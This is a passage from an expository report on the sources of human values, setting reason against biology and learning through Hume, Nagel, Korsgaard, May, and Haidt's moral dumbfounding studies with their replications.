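# Where Human Values Come From: Reason, Biology, Learning, and the Case for Several Sources

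## What does it mean to ask where a value comes from?

Human values are the lasting concerns that guide what people choose and how they judge, from honesty and kindness to comfort, status and piety. Philosophers, psychologists and biologists have long disagreed about where they come from. Some philosophers have treated values as conclusions people reach by reasoning. Biologists since Darwin have looked to natural selection, the process by which inherited traits that help their bearers reproduce become common. Many psychologists and anthropologists have looked to upbringing and culture. Some of the disagreement is real, but some arises because people use "value" and "source" in several senses and are often trying to explain different things.

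### Values, final and instrumental

Here, a value is a lasting concern that guides a person's choices and judgments across situations. It need not be moral, so prizing adventure counts as much as prizing justice. *Basic Human Values*, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, similarly defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. An attitude is narrower. Dislike of a particular tax is an attitude, while the concern for fairness behind it is a value, because it also shapes what the same person thinks of a referee or a will. People also rank their values. Almost everyone cares about both safety and novelty, but people differ in which they put first. *Understanding values* (Schwartz, 2022) adds that people seldom notice their values influencing them until a decision brings one they cherish into conflict with another.

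Some values depend on others. A woman who exercises will probably say she does it for her health. If asked what is good about health, she may name something further, or she may answer, as in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), that being healthy just is a good way to be. If she stops there, health is a final value for her, something she cares about for its own sake, and exercise is an instrumental value, something she cares about as a means. She may also love exercise for its own sake, since people can value one thing in both ways at once, as Tenen (2022) notes in *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ*.

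Final value, which a thing has when it is valued for its own sake, is different from intrinsic value, which comes from the thing itself. Writers often use the two terms interchangeably, but Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argues for keeping them apart. Tenen's example of a family heirloom shows why. A man may treasure his grandfather's watch for its own sake, but only because it was his grandfather's, which is a fact about the watch's history and not about the watch itself.

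The origin of an instrumental value is usually easy to explain. The woman exercises because she wants to be healthy and believes that exercise will help. The final value at the end of the chain still needs an explanation.

Philosophers disagree about what valuing is, and their definitions can favor one account of where values come from before anyone looks at the evidence. Among the definitions Tenen collects, David Lewis's says that to value something is to desire to desire it, which favors desire as a source. Thomas Scanlon's says that to value something is to take oneself to have reasons for certain positive attitudes and actions toward it. This favors reason, because a creature that cannot think about reasons would have no values at all. Schwartz describes values as beliefs bound up with emotion, which favors neither source and so better suits an inquiry into causes.

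### Schwartz's circle

Researchers who compare the values of twins, generations or nations need a way to measure them, and many use Schwartz's model. It contains ten basic values, each with its own underlying goal, and groups them into four "higher-order" values.

| Basic value | What a person who holds it is after | Higher-order value |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Understanding, tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |
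| Benevolence | The welfare of people one deals with often | Self-transcendence |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would harm others or break social rules | Conservation |
| Security | Safety and stability for oneself, one's relationships and society | Conservation |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
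| Achievement | Personal success by society's standards | Self-enhancement |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Self-enhancement and openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |

The ten values form a circle, so the bottom row of the table joins the top. Neighboring values have similar motives, and values on opposite sides conflict. A person pursuing success will find it easy to pursue power as well, but harder to set aside their own goals to help a friend. The circle is organized around two oppositions, one between self-enhancement and self-transcendence and the other between openness to change and conservation.

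Researchers can test the circle by comparing people's values with their opinions. If an opinion correlates most positively with one value and most negatively with another, its correlations with the remaining eight should fall steadily around the circle from the first to the second. Schwartz compared values with opinions among more than 35,000 participants in the European Social Survey of 2002–3. Respondents who stressed conformity and tradition were less likely to agree that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, while those who stressed universalism or hedonism were more likely to.

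Schwartz reports evidence for the circular structure in samples from 67 nations but concedes that it is harder to establish whether the list of values is complete. Local researchers in 18 countries added items that they thought the questionnaire had missed, and these behaved like items for the ten existing values. A later version of the model splits the ten into 19 narrower values, and *Measuring the refined theory of individual values* (2022) found them in the predicted order across 49 cultural groups. *Beyond culture and the family* (2020), a review of twin studies, sorts its results by the model's four higher-order values.

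All this is good evidence about how values relate to one another, but much weaker evidence about where they come from. Schwartz derives the ten values from three requirements of human life: the needs of the body, the need to coordinate with other people, and the need of groups to survive. Those requirements explain why the values are useful, but people could have come to hold values that meet them through natural selection, through generations of parents teaching their children what works, or through thinking about how to live together. Finding the same circle of values in 67 nations is consistent with all three explanations.

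### Cause, discovery and correctness

The word "source" can also mean a place to find out what one's values are. Wei Dai's *Outline of Possible Sources of Values*, a post on an online discussion forum, opens with "I don't know what my values are" and lists places where a person, or an AI built to serve people, might look for them. These include gods and other humans, a person's past and predicted behavior, habits and adopted social roles, explicit reasoning, reactions to moral arguments, and intuitions about cases and principles. The post ends by asking readers for anything left out, and some suggested additions, which is one sign that the list of known candidates may be incomplete.

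One commenter objected that the list conflated three meanings of "source": how a person discovers what they value, what makes a value correct (if anything does), and what caused the person to hold the value. Wei Dai accepted the objection.

A man who values friendship may have discovered this only after he moved to a new city and was miserable there. The cause may be an inherited need for company or a childhood in a close-knit village. Whether friendship deserves the importance he gives it is a question for moral philosophy, and neither how he discovered the value nor what caused it answers that question. The commenter's example was Kant's ethics, in which a person discovers duties by conscious reasoning, but the facts that make them binding are supposed to exist outside any human mind, as mathematical truths do. A historian could accept or reject this account and still ask what led a particular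 reader of Kant to care about duty.

In this report, a source of a value is a cause that helps explain why a person or a population has that value. We can identify a value's source without deciding whether the value is a good one to have.

The question of what causes a value is not entirely separate from the question of whether it is correct, though. In an essay for the magazine Nautilus, the philosopher William FitzPatrick contrasts morality seen "from the outside", as a set of facts that scientists explain by causes, with morality seen "from the inside", by someone who holds a belief for reasons. Someone who believes it is wrong to deny girls an education, for example, will say that sex has nothing to do with the capacity to learn and that the harm to the girls is serious. If there are moral truths and people can grasp them, FitzPatrick argues, then grasping one is part of the explanation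 of why a person believes it. Whether a belief is correct would then matter to explaining what caused it. Researchers can still study much of the causal question without answering the philosophical one. For example, they can test whether hearing an argument changes what people value, regardless of whether the argument is sound.

### Capacity, common values and differences

Even once "source" is defined, "Where do values come from?" covers at least three questions: where the capacity to value anything at all comes from, where the values most humans share come from, and where the differences between people and between societies come from. A good answer to one of these questions may be a bad answer to the others.

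In *The Difference of Being Human*, the biologist Francisco Ayala (2010) attributes much of the dispute over whether morality is biological to a failure to separate the capacity for moral judgment from the content of moral codes. Scientists who call morality biological tend to mean the capacity, while philosophers who call it cultural tend to mean the codes. Ayala compares morality to language, where biology gives people the ability to speak but does not determine whether they speak Spanish or Chinese. Darwin drew a similar distinction in 1871, when he wrote that any social animal with human-like intelligence would acquire a conscience, though it might approve of very different conduct from ours.

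Loyalty to kin shows how far the answers can come apart.

A woman who is loyal to her family on principle, and not just from impulse, must be able to foresee how her actions will affect them, judge those effects as better or worse, and choose accordingly. Ayala argues that these abilities came with high general intelligence, so that natural selection produced the capacity for ethics only as a by-product. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology*, the more common view is that selection favored the capacity for moral judgment directly, perhaps because it helped groups cooperate. Both explanations are evolutionary, but neither explains why family is among the things people care about.

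The claim that people value family nearly everywhere seems well supported. In *Is it good to cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) searched ethnographic accounts of 60 societies for moral views of seven kinds of cooperation. Curry describes helping one's family as one of several universal rules (World Economic Forum, 2019). An obvious possible cause is an inherited tendency to favor relatives, like that found in many other animals. Such a tendency could also act indirectly, by shaping "family first" customs that each generation teaches to the next (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

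Neither explanation accounts for the differences between people or between societies. Imagine two brothers, one of whom gives up his job to nurse their father while the other pays for a care home and visits on Sundays. Both can value things, and both value their father. They might act differently because of money, religion, a wife's opinion or temperament. Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam write in *Values in Middle Childhood* that theories of value development have usually traced people's priorities to culture and family, but that several studies suggest genes also contribute to the differences between individuals. In a survey of students and teachers in 20 countries that Curry and colleagues summarize, benevolence, tradition and conformity mattered more in communal societies, while self-direction, stimulation and universalism mattered more in societies built around contracts between individuals.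 An instinct that all humans share cannot by itself explain that contrast, because people in both kinds of society have it.

It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and conclude that genes play no part in a value because they don't explain how people differ in it. If everyone loved their children equally, a study of differences between people would find nothing for genes to explain, but that love might still be inherited, just as having a heart is.

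### Three claims in their strongest form

A single-source account is the claim that one kind of cause explains human values and that the others add nothing substantial. Each of the three considered here is easier to defend than its opponents tend to admit.

If reason is the only source, people come to their basic values by seeing the reasons for them, much as they accept a theorem by following its proof. Mathematicians need brains and schooling, but nobody cites their ancestry or childhoods to explain why they accept a theorem. A defender of this view can likewise attribute moral disagreement to errors, missing facts or incomplete reasoning. On this account, biology and upbringing enable people to think but otherwise mostly interfere with their reasoning.

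A defender of biology argues that ancestors who cared about their children, their allies and their own standing left more descendants, who inherited these concerns. On this view, culture shapes how people express the concerns, and people come up with arguments for them afterwards. An inherited disposition can also depend on circumstances, which helps explain why customs vary. FitzPatrick describes a theory by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, in which evolution gave people dispositions both to include outsiders and to exclude them, and signs of threat determine which one becomes active. A strict biological account would explain every difference between societies in this way, and would attribute the remaining differences between individuals to their genes.

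The case for learning assumes that newborns have bodily pleasures and pains and a general ability to learn, but no values. They acquire values through training, which here means all shaping of values by experience, including reward and punishment, imitation, teaching and culture. On this view, if two infants from distant societies were exchanged, each would grow up with the values of its new society. The traditional evidence is the great variety of moral codes. Ayala notes that William Paley and Harriet Martineau, both of whom Darwin read, used this variety to argue that morality is a matter of convention. Values found everywhere are also consistent with this account, because every society has to raise children and settle disputes, and so has reason to teach some of the same lessons.

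Few authors hold any of these claims without qualification. E. O. Wilson wanted to take ethics out of the hands of philosophers for a time and "biologicize" it, but he claimed only that evolution and brain science cover most of the known facts about moral behavior. Ayala attributes moral codes largely to culture but adds that biological predispositions, such as the one toward parental care, influence them. FitzPatrick defends the role of reasons but grants that biological and social causes also play important parts. The commenter who answered Wei Dai held a mixed-source account, meaning one in which at least two kinds of cause contribute separately. In that commenter's account, the causes are evolved intuitions and cultural ones, and conscious reasoning works on both.

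The single-source claims are therefore best treated as limiting cases, which are useful because it is fairly clear what would count against each. The claim for reason is weakened if two people who know the same facts and reason equally well still hold different final values because of how they were born or raised. Teaching or argument that changes values in ways no inherited disposition explains would count against the claim for biology. The claim for learning fails if children care about things that nothing in their experience could have taught them to care about.

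## Can reason by itself give a person a value?

If reason were the only source of human values, a person who began with no values could in principle reach them all by thinking. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that such a person could not reach any. Philosophers who consider reason the main source of values have been responding to Hume ever since.

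### Hume's argument

Hume means something fairly narrow by reason. For Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, to reason is either to work out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or to learn from experience what exists and what causes what. A later section of the same book, *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, applies this to morals. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

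1. By reasoning, people discover only relations between ideas and matters of fact, including causes and effects.
2. No discovery of either kind moves anyone to act unless they already care about something it bears on.
3. Moral convictions do move people to act, and also hold them back.
4. So people cannot get their moral convictions from reasoning alone.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Hume's example is a merchant adding up his accounts. The merchant cares about the total because he wants to pay his debts and buy things at market. A man with no such wants could do the same sum without caring about the result. Likewise, if someone is indifferent to both a cause and its effect, learning that they are connected will not make them care about either.

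Hume also argues that passions such as anger and thirst, unlike beliefs, do not represent the world. A belief can be false, and reasoning can show that it is. Anger and thirst represent nothing, so reasoning cannot show them to be false. Hume does allow that a passion can rest on a belief in something that does not exist, as when a child fears a ghost, or can lead someone to choose means that will not work, but in these cases it is the belief that is unreasonable. Apart from such cases, he holds that no preference is contrary to reason, however selfish or selfless. His examples include preferring the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger and accepting total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness.

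Hume thought Premise 3 was obvious, because duty keeps people from doing things they would like to do, and nobody would bother to teach morality if it had no such effect. One may doubt that the premise holds for moral opinions, since a person can agree that eating meat is wrong and still eat it. But it holds for values, because a value is by definition a concern that guides choice.

People often feel that reason has moved them against their desires. Hume's explanation is that some desires, such as benevolence, love of life and kindness to children, are calm. They usually cause so little commotion that people mistake them for reasoning, which causes none. On this account, a father who gets up at three in the morning to comfort a baby may think that reason has overruled his wish to sleep, when his calm desire to care for the child has done so. If Hume is right, nobody can settle by introspection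 whether reason alone moved them.

Hume grants that reasoning helps produce many human desires. It can excite a desire by revealing that something desirable exists, and it shows people how to get it. He denies only that reasoning could produce a desire in someone who cared about nothing to begin with. His famous line that reason is "the slave of the passions" concerns where goals come from, and leaves room for much reasoning about how to reach them.

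### Rationalist replies

Hume says that the only way to escape his conclusion is to maintain that reason can motivate people. Rationalists, who hold that reasoning produces moral judgments and values, have tried to defend this claim in several ways.

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel tries to show that reason alone can motivate a person, and he begins with prudence. Suppose a woman will move to Italy next year and need to speak Italian there, but she has no wish to study today. Nagel holds that she has a reason to study now simply because she will have a reason to speak the language later, and that recognizing this can be enough to make her do it. She may then want to study, but her reasoning produces that desire rather than starting from it. On his view, a person who could never be moved by such thoughts fails to treat the present as one time among others that are equally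 real.

Nagel then applies the same argument to relations between people. Asking a man "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" invites him to notice that he would resent the treatment as well as dislike it. Resenting it would involve thinking that the other person had a reason to stop. But if his pain gives others a reason to stop hurting him, their pain also gives him a reason to stop hurting them. Nagel argues that to deny this, he would have to stop seeing himself as one person among others who are equally real.

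In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard (1992) starts from the human ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether it is a reason to act. To answer, a person needs a conception of who they are that makes their actions seem worth doing, such as being a mother, a doctor or someone's friend. Korsgaard calls this a practical identity. A person can give up any particular identity, but cannot give up having one altogether and still act for reasons. People need one because they are reflective creatures, which is what Korsgaard means by their humanity. She concludes that anyone who treats anything as a reason is committed to valuing their own humanity. In a later restatement, *Valuing Our Humanity*, she argues that when people treat what is good for them as good absolutely, they express a value that they necessarily place on themselves. She concedes that this does not yet give anyone obligations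 to others, and argues for that step separately.

In *Universality and the Reflective Self*, Nagel (1996) asks of this account why the reflective self must decide anything rather than passively observe its desires, why it must decide on the basis of general reasons, and how it finds out what those reasons are. The last question matters most here because its answer will identify what supplies the content of a person's values. What people are committed to valuing can also differ from what they do value. Many people value humanity without ever having followed Korsgaard's argument, and presumably some who have followed it go on much as before. To explain where values come from, a Kantian has to add that people actually do some such reasoning, perhaps without noticing.

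In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith agrees with Hume that every action needs a desire as well as a belief, but denies that every desire has to come from an earlier one. He holds that to believe one has a reason to do something is to believe that one would want oneself to do it if one were fully rational. A fully rational person knows the relevant facts, has no false beliefs, and has coherent and unified desires. Someone who believes they have a reason to do something but has no desire to do it is incoherent by their own standards, and rational people tend to correct incoherence. A belief can therefore produce a new desire without help from an old one. Smith's account also requires fully rational people to end up wanting the same things, since otherwise no reasons would hold for everybody. He thinks they would, and points to the role of moral argument in ending old disagreements about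 slavery.

Moral realists, who believe that there are moral truths independent of anyone's opinion, can reply, like FitzPatrick, that people hold some values because they have grasped such a truth. But Hume remarks that knowing virtue is different from conforming the will to it, so a realist must also show that grasping the truth would motivate any mind that grasped it. Some realists accept that burden. Others hold that moral truths motivate only people who already want to do what is right, but this concedes Hume's point about where values come from, because the desire to do right came first.

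### A coherent but cruel agent

Gibbard (1999), discussing Korsgaard's lectures in *Morality as consistency in living*, presents a hard case for all these replies. He imagines an ideally coherent Caligula, named after the Roman emperor notorious for cruelty, whose one aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. This Caligula has no false beliefs, makes no logical errors and chooses effective means. Can reasoning give him a concern for his victims?

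Nagel could accuse Caligula of failing to see other people as real. But Caligula does seem to see them as real, since hurting them would otherwise be pointless. He might agree that pain gives a reason to the person in pain but deny that it gives him one. Nagel later gave up the claim that every reason must hold for everyone, which leaves this reply open to Caligula.

Korsgaard can insist that Caligula must value his own humanity because he acts. Street (2012), in *Coming to Terms with Contingency*, objects that neither of two readings of "if you are an agent, you must value your humanity" helps her. If it is a claim about what there is reason to value, it assumes the sort of independent fact that Korsgaard wanted to do without. If it is a claim about what an agent is, like "parents have children", it gives nobody a reason to do anything. A Kantian can answer that some things are means to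 any end. Caligula has to be alive to torture people, so he has a reason to stay alive no matter what he wants. That seems right, but it gives him only an instrumental value, and the question was whether reasoning could give him a final one.

Smith has to predict that Caligula would lose his desire to be cruel if he became fully rational, but it is hard to see why he would. If full rationality only requires that a person's desires fit together, desires organized around cruelty can fit together as well as desires organized around kindness. If it requires more than that, the extra condition looks like a moral value presented as a requirement of reason.

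The realist is in a better position because they can say that Caligula is coherent but mistaken. But Caligula reasons perfectly, so the realist needs to explain why he missed the truth. If he missed it because he was born without pity, or because nobody taught him to feel it, then something besides reasoning explains why other people have the values he lacks.

Rationalists have a hard case of their own. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is wholly indifferent to what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. He has made no factual mistake, yet most people feel that his reasoning has gone wrong, not just that his taste is unusual. Street defends him. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) sets out one interpretation she considers, in which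 his preferences change at midnight. On Tuesday he regrets the agonizing operation he scheduled earlier, so he is effectively in conflict with himself at different times. That conflict could explain why he seems irrational, without any rule of reason against indifference to Tuesdays as such. The intuition that he is irrational remains strong, though, and Hume's supporters have to explain it away.

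This Caligula is also a hypothetical character. If he is possible, reasoning does not lead every conceivable agent to the same values, but it might still produce values in human beings, who are not much like him.

### Optimistic rationalism

In *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind*, May (2018) defends a view he calls optimistic rationalism. He argues that ordinary moral judgment and motivation are fundamentally matters of reasoning, and that both are in better order than many psychologists believe. His argument is about actual human beings, and it relies more on psychology than on the idea of a rational agent.

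May (2019), in *Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind*, supports the case for reason partly by reviewing the evidence that feelings drive moral judgment, which he finds weak. In one famous experiment, people who inhaled a foul smell seemed to judge incest more harshly than a control group did, but later meta-analyses suggest that such effects are tiny or perhaps nonexistent. Psychopaths, who have little guilt or compassion, seem to be better evidence, but May points out that they also reason badly. They are impulsive and imprudent, have poor attention spans, and struggle to learn from punishment. He thinks these failings can explain whatever trouble they have in telling right from wrong. The same failings mean that psychopaths, the closest real people to Caligula, are far from ideally coherent.

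May argues that much reasoning is unconscious. Someone watching the opening of a film may gather that two characters are a couple who have just had a fight, without consciously working through any steps. Similarly, people judging an action quickly consider whether the harm was intentional, whether the person acted or failed to act, and whether the harm was a means or a side effect. May and a colleague pooled more than 100 studies with over 24,000 participants and concluded that the difference between means and side effect has a real but small influence on moral judgment. He gives emotion a supporting role. A video of Syrian refugees may persuade viewers that their country should take refugees in, but on May's account it does so by drawing attention to suffering that the viewers had not fully recognized.

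To answer Hume, May has to explain how people reach moral beliefs and also show that those beliefs can create desires. He describes a man who realizes on a meditation retreat that he is a bit of a jerk, because he boasts and rarely asks about other people's problems. May argues that this conviction creates a new desire to change. A follower of Hume will say that the man must have wanted to be a good person all along. May replies that there is no empirical reason to assume an earlier desire in every such case.

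May draws further support from experiments on cheating. In some of them, many participants flipped a coin to decide who would get a reward, and about 90% of the time the result favored the person flipping. Those who cheated on the flip rated their own conduct as moral, whereas people who skipped the coin did not. May infers that the cheaters cared about being able to justify themselves, since people who cared only about the reward would not have bothered with the coin. The inference is plausible, but it does not count against Hume. May himself describes the concern to do right as an intrinsic concern that most people have, and Hume's premise 2 requires exactly such a concern, already in place before the experiment. In *Joshua May's Reply* (2018), a response to a blogger's discussion of the book, May agrees that the research is not very useful for settling this dispute and says that he is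 mostly playing defense there.

### Does May count too much as reasoning?

Antti Kauppinen accepts much of what May says about the experiments but thinks it does little to refute sentimentalism, the rival view that feeling produces moral judgments and values. In *What Is Sentimentalism?*, he cites Adam Smith, who held that people make most moral judgments by applying general rules they have reached by reasoning. On this account, feeling explains how people first came to see certain kinds of conduct as wrong. A person who has learned the rules from others might then apply them without feeling anything, so experiments with foul smells cannot refute the view.

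Kauppinen's main complaint is that May counts too much as inference. According to May, a person who classes an object as furniture infers this from its resemblance to sofas, chairs and tables. Kauppinen answers that noticing the resemblance already takes the ability to recognize furniture, so the supposed inference explains nothing. Recognizing that an act is cruel may be equally direct. To make a real inference, a person must believe some premises and base the conclusion on them, and much of the mental processing that May cites does not meet that standard.

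Even if May's broad notion of inference is right, Kauppinen continues, the evidence shows people inferring facts about who did what, whether it was on purpose or by accident, and with what result. Hume would agree that moral judgment often takes a lot of such reasoning. The dispute is about the step from "he meant to hurt her" to "he did wrong". Anyone can infer from "Clinton lied" and "lying is wrong" that Clinton did something wrong, but this doesn't explain where "lying is wrong" came from. If people infer it from some further moral premise, the same question arises about that one. Traditional intuitionists say that some moral principles are self-evident, so that anyone who understands them is justified in believing them. Many sentimentalists say that people generalize from the resentment they feel at particular lies. Kauppinen finds plenty in May's book about reasoning from moral principles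 but nothing about how people reason their way to them.

May (2019), in *Defending optimistic rationalism*, responds by elaborating his account of moral reasoning and maintains that rationalism can capture the insights his critics thought only sentimentalists and Humeans could explain. He also admits some limits to the book's scope. Two arguments from the précis bear directly on Kauppinen's charge. One is that it would be arbitrary to reserve the word "reasoning" for conscious thought when so much thinking is unconscious. The other is that emotions influence moral thinking in the same way they influence other thinking. For example, surprise at an unexpected mathematical claim can direct a person's attention to new information and so change what they infer, but this does not mean that mathematics is founded on surprise.

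These arguments partly defend a broad notion of inference, but they do little to explain the first moral premises. A child might work out that lying is wrong after often seeing adults get angry with liars. The child would be reasoning to a principle, but would be relying on other people's disapproval and would still need to care about that disapproval.

### From neighbors to strangers

Suppose a woman named Ruth cares about her neighbors. When the old man next door breaks his hip she does his shopping, expects nothing for it, and is glad for his sake when he recovers. She gives no thought to people abroad. Then a friend argues with her over several evenings, and a few months later Ruth is sending money to a clinic in Malawi and worrying about its patients. The argument goes like this:

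| Step | What Ruth accepts | Where she got it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | My neighbors' suffering matters for its own sake. | Given. She cared about them before the argument began. |
| 2 | It matters because of what it is like for them, and not because they live near me. | Part given, part reasoning. Her friend asks whether she would stop caring if the old man moved to another country. Her reaction ("of course not") is given, and she generalizes from it. |
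| 3 | People in Malawi suffer in the same way. | Reasoning from evidence. |
| 4 | I should treat cases alike if they are alike in everything that matters. | Reasoning, if consistency is a requirement of reason. |
| 5 | So the suffering of people in Malawi matters for its own sake too. | Reasoning, from steps 1 to 4. |
| 6 | I can relieve some of it at little cost to myself. | Reasoning from evidence. |
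| 7 | So I have a reason to send money. | Reasoning, from steps 5 and 6. |

Most of the steps in the table are reasoning, and without them Ruth would have gone on ignoring the clinic. But the argument also depends on her reactions at steps 1 and 2. Her brother hears the same argument and rejects step 2. He helps the old man because they are neighbors, and he thinks that if the man moved away, his new neighbors should look after him. He has the facts right and makes no logical error, but he reacts differently from Ruth to the imagined case. May uses a similar example, in which people deny any duty to help refugees mainly because the refugees are far away, and assumes everyone can agree that distance in itself is morally irrelevant. Perhaps nearly everyone can, but the reasoning starts from that agreement.

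Consistency also does not determine how Ruth should resolve the inconsistency. She could treat the two cases alike by ceasing to care about the old man. She extends her concern to strangers instead because her attachment to him is stronger than her indifference to them, and she did not get that attachment from any step in the argument.

Accepting step 7 is also different from actually caring. For Hume, Ruth's existing dislike of suffering now has a new object. For May, her new belief could have produced the new concern without help from any existing desire, and her story fits both accounts. Experiments can test whether real people who accept such arguments go on to give money.

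### Creating a value and revising one

In one sense the argument did give Ruth a new final value. She cares about the patients in Malawi for their own sake and not as a means of helping her neighbors, and she would not have come to care about them without the argument. But the new value is an extension of an old one. Without step 1, the rest of the table gives her no reason to care about anyone. Reason would create a final value in the stronger sense only if she reached it from premises that did not express or depend on any existing concern. Hume thought this impossible, and Korsgaard's argument from what it takes to act at all is perhaps the most ambitious attempt to do it.

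Reasoning can also rank values. Ruth has a limited amount to give, and she may decide on reflection that medicine for a child in Malawi should come before new curtains for the old man next door. She already cared about both, and her reasoning changes which she puts first.

Reason can also remove values. Hume's example is a man who longs for a fruit until someone convinces him that it tastes bad. People can lose final values, the things they value for their own sake, in the same way. If a man treasures what he believes is his grandfather's watch and then learns that it belonged to a lodger, he will probably stop treasuring it, even though he valued it for its own sake. He still loves his grandfather, and that love explains why the discovery matters to him.

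A defender of reason can still argue that reasoning could produce much of the detail in an adult's values, if people start out with a few rough concerns and spend their lives extending some, ranking them and dropping those that rest on mistakes. But unless an argument like Korsgaard's succeeds, the rough concerns need another explanation. Ruth did not reason her way into caring about the old man next door, and her concern presumably came from her inherited nature, her upbringing or both.

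## Does moral reasoning change what people value and do?

The argument about the clinic in Malawi changed Ruth in three ways. She judged that she had a reason to help, she sent money, and she came to care about the patients for their own sake. Real people can change in one of these ways without the others. A man may agree that he ought to give and still keep his money, or give because his friends do, without caring about the patients. Psychologists can measure judgments with a questionnaire and, with more difficulty, conduct. A change in final values is much harder to detect, because people can say and do the same things for different reasons.

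### Haidt's intuitionist model

Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, argued that reasoning seldom produces even our moral judgments. On this account, a person who hears about an act usually has a moral intuition, an immediate feeling of approval or disapproval, without being aware of any steps that led to it. Reasoning, which for Haidt is conscious and takes effort, tends to begin afterwards, when somebody asks for a justification. The person then looks for arguments that support the judgment they have already made, although they feel as if they are weighing the case impartially.

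Haidt does give reasoning some influence. One person's arguments can change another's judgment, though he thinks they work by triggering a new feeling in the listener and not by their logic. People also pick up judgments from their friends without any argument. Someone thinking alone may imagine being in another person's place and come to feel differently. Occasionally people reason their way to a judgment that goes against their first intuition, but Haidt expects this mainly when the intuition is weak.

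Haidt and May disagree partly over terms. May counts fast, unconscious inference as reasoning, while Haidt would call its result an intuition. Both could accept that someone who condemned a punch within half a second had first unconsciously registered that it was deliberate. But Haidt also makes the empirical claim that the arguments people offer for their moral views mostly don't cause those views. If he is right, anyone looking for the source of people's values should look at where their intuitions come from.

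Some of Haidt's evidence comes from research on biased thinking. In one experiment, students with strong opinions about the death penalty read research on both sides, then accepted the findings that supported their views and criticized the rest. Other evidence comes from interviews about acts that are offensive but apparently harmless, such as eating one's own dog after it has died. People's reports of how much it would bother them to see the act predicted their condemnation better than their beliefs about harm did.

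### Moral dumbfounding

The best-known evidence comes from *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000), which reports interviews with 31 students at the University of Virginia. The students heard a story about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who sleep together once on holiday. The two use two kinds of contraception, enjoy the sex, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer then challenged students' reasons for condemning the siblings. If a student mentioned inbreeding, the interviewer could point to the contraception. The share of students who said that what the siblings did was all right rose from 20% to only 32%. According to Haidt, many of the others ended by saying that they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong.

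Haidt calls this state moral dumbfounding. The argument is that if people keep a judgment after losing every reason for it, the judgment probably did not depend on those reasons.

One difficulty is that everybody eventually runs out of reasons. A woman who exercises for her health may be unable to say why health is good, and this doesn't show that she is confused. The belief that brothers and sisters shouldn't have sex could be a stopping point of the same kind.

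Another difficulty is that the students may not have believed the story. In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) asked 24 students to rate how believable its details were, from 0 to 100. The claim that the siblings would keep their secret averaged 83, but the claim that their relationship would not suffer averaged 25, and the claim that nobody would be worse off averaged 20.

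Royzman and colleagues then repeated the interviews with 28 other students, 21 of whom disapproved. The interviewer insisted to 19 of these that no harm had occurred or would occur, but none gave way. Of all 21, 15 appeared dumbfounded, agreeing at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet when the researchers asked directly, all 21 said they could not believe that the siblings' night together would have no bad consequences. Most of those who had dropped their reasons said they had felt pressed to, or had assumed that the rules of the exercise required it.

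In a third study, with 53 students, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no such reasons. Only 14 students both accepted that the siblings had done no harm and believed that breaking a moral rule is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of the 14 had nevertheless condemned the siblings, and the researchers interviewed them about the contradiction. One changed her verdict, another gave up the principle, and a third said he had only been reporting what most people think, which left one student of the 53 who was fully dumbfounded.

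This is strong evidence that the original interviews exaggerated how often people have no reasons, but weaker evidence that the reasons came before the disapproval. Royzman and colleagues grant that people tend to infer that an act is harmful from their belief that it is wrong, so some of the students may have expected the siblings to suffer because they already disapproved.

Cillian McHugh, who defends dumbfounding, acknowledged in his doctoral thesis, *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018), that the direct evidence for it had come from a single study. He and his colleagues later argued that agreeing with a reason on a researcher's list does not show that one's judgment depends on it. If it did, the person should be able to state the reason unprompted and should apply it to other cases. When they excluded only the people who met stricter tests of this kind, they again found dumbfounded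 participants.

In *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019) suggest that people may condemn Julie and Mark for having sex because it was risky, even if they accept that it turned out well, just as most people condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely. In their version of the story, Julie and Mark are first cousins. Among 205 people, those who thought harm had been more likely tended to judge the act more wrong, with a correlation of 0.61. Disgust correlated with condemnation more strongly, at 0.80, and it also correlated with perceived risk, so these figures can't show which of the two led people to condemn the act. In a more informative experiment, people judged more severely when the researchers drew their attention to harms that could have happened but didn't. A consideration that counts as a reason therefore changed their judgments,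 although Haidt could reply that picturing a ruined family changes how people feel.

Researchers have also tried to change people's feelings without changing their reasons, as in the foul-smell experiment that May discusses. A 2015 meta-analysis of research on such "incidental" disgust, by Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin, found at most a small effect on moral judgment, which disappeared when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. This counts against the idea that any passing feeling of disgust will sway a moral judgment. It is much weaker evidence about disgust at the act itself, because a smell in the room may not reproduce that feeling well.

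All of these studies measured judgments about other people's behavior, and none required participants to act. The students presumably disapproved of incest long before the interviews, so the studies bear on what maintains a moral conviction but can't show how people first acquired it.

### Philosophy students and meat

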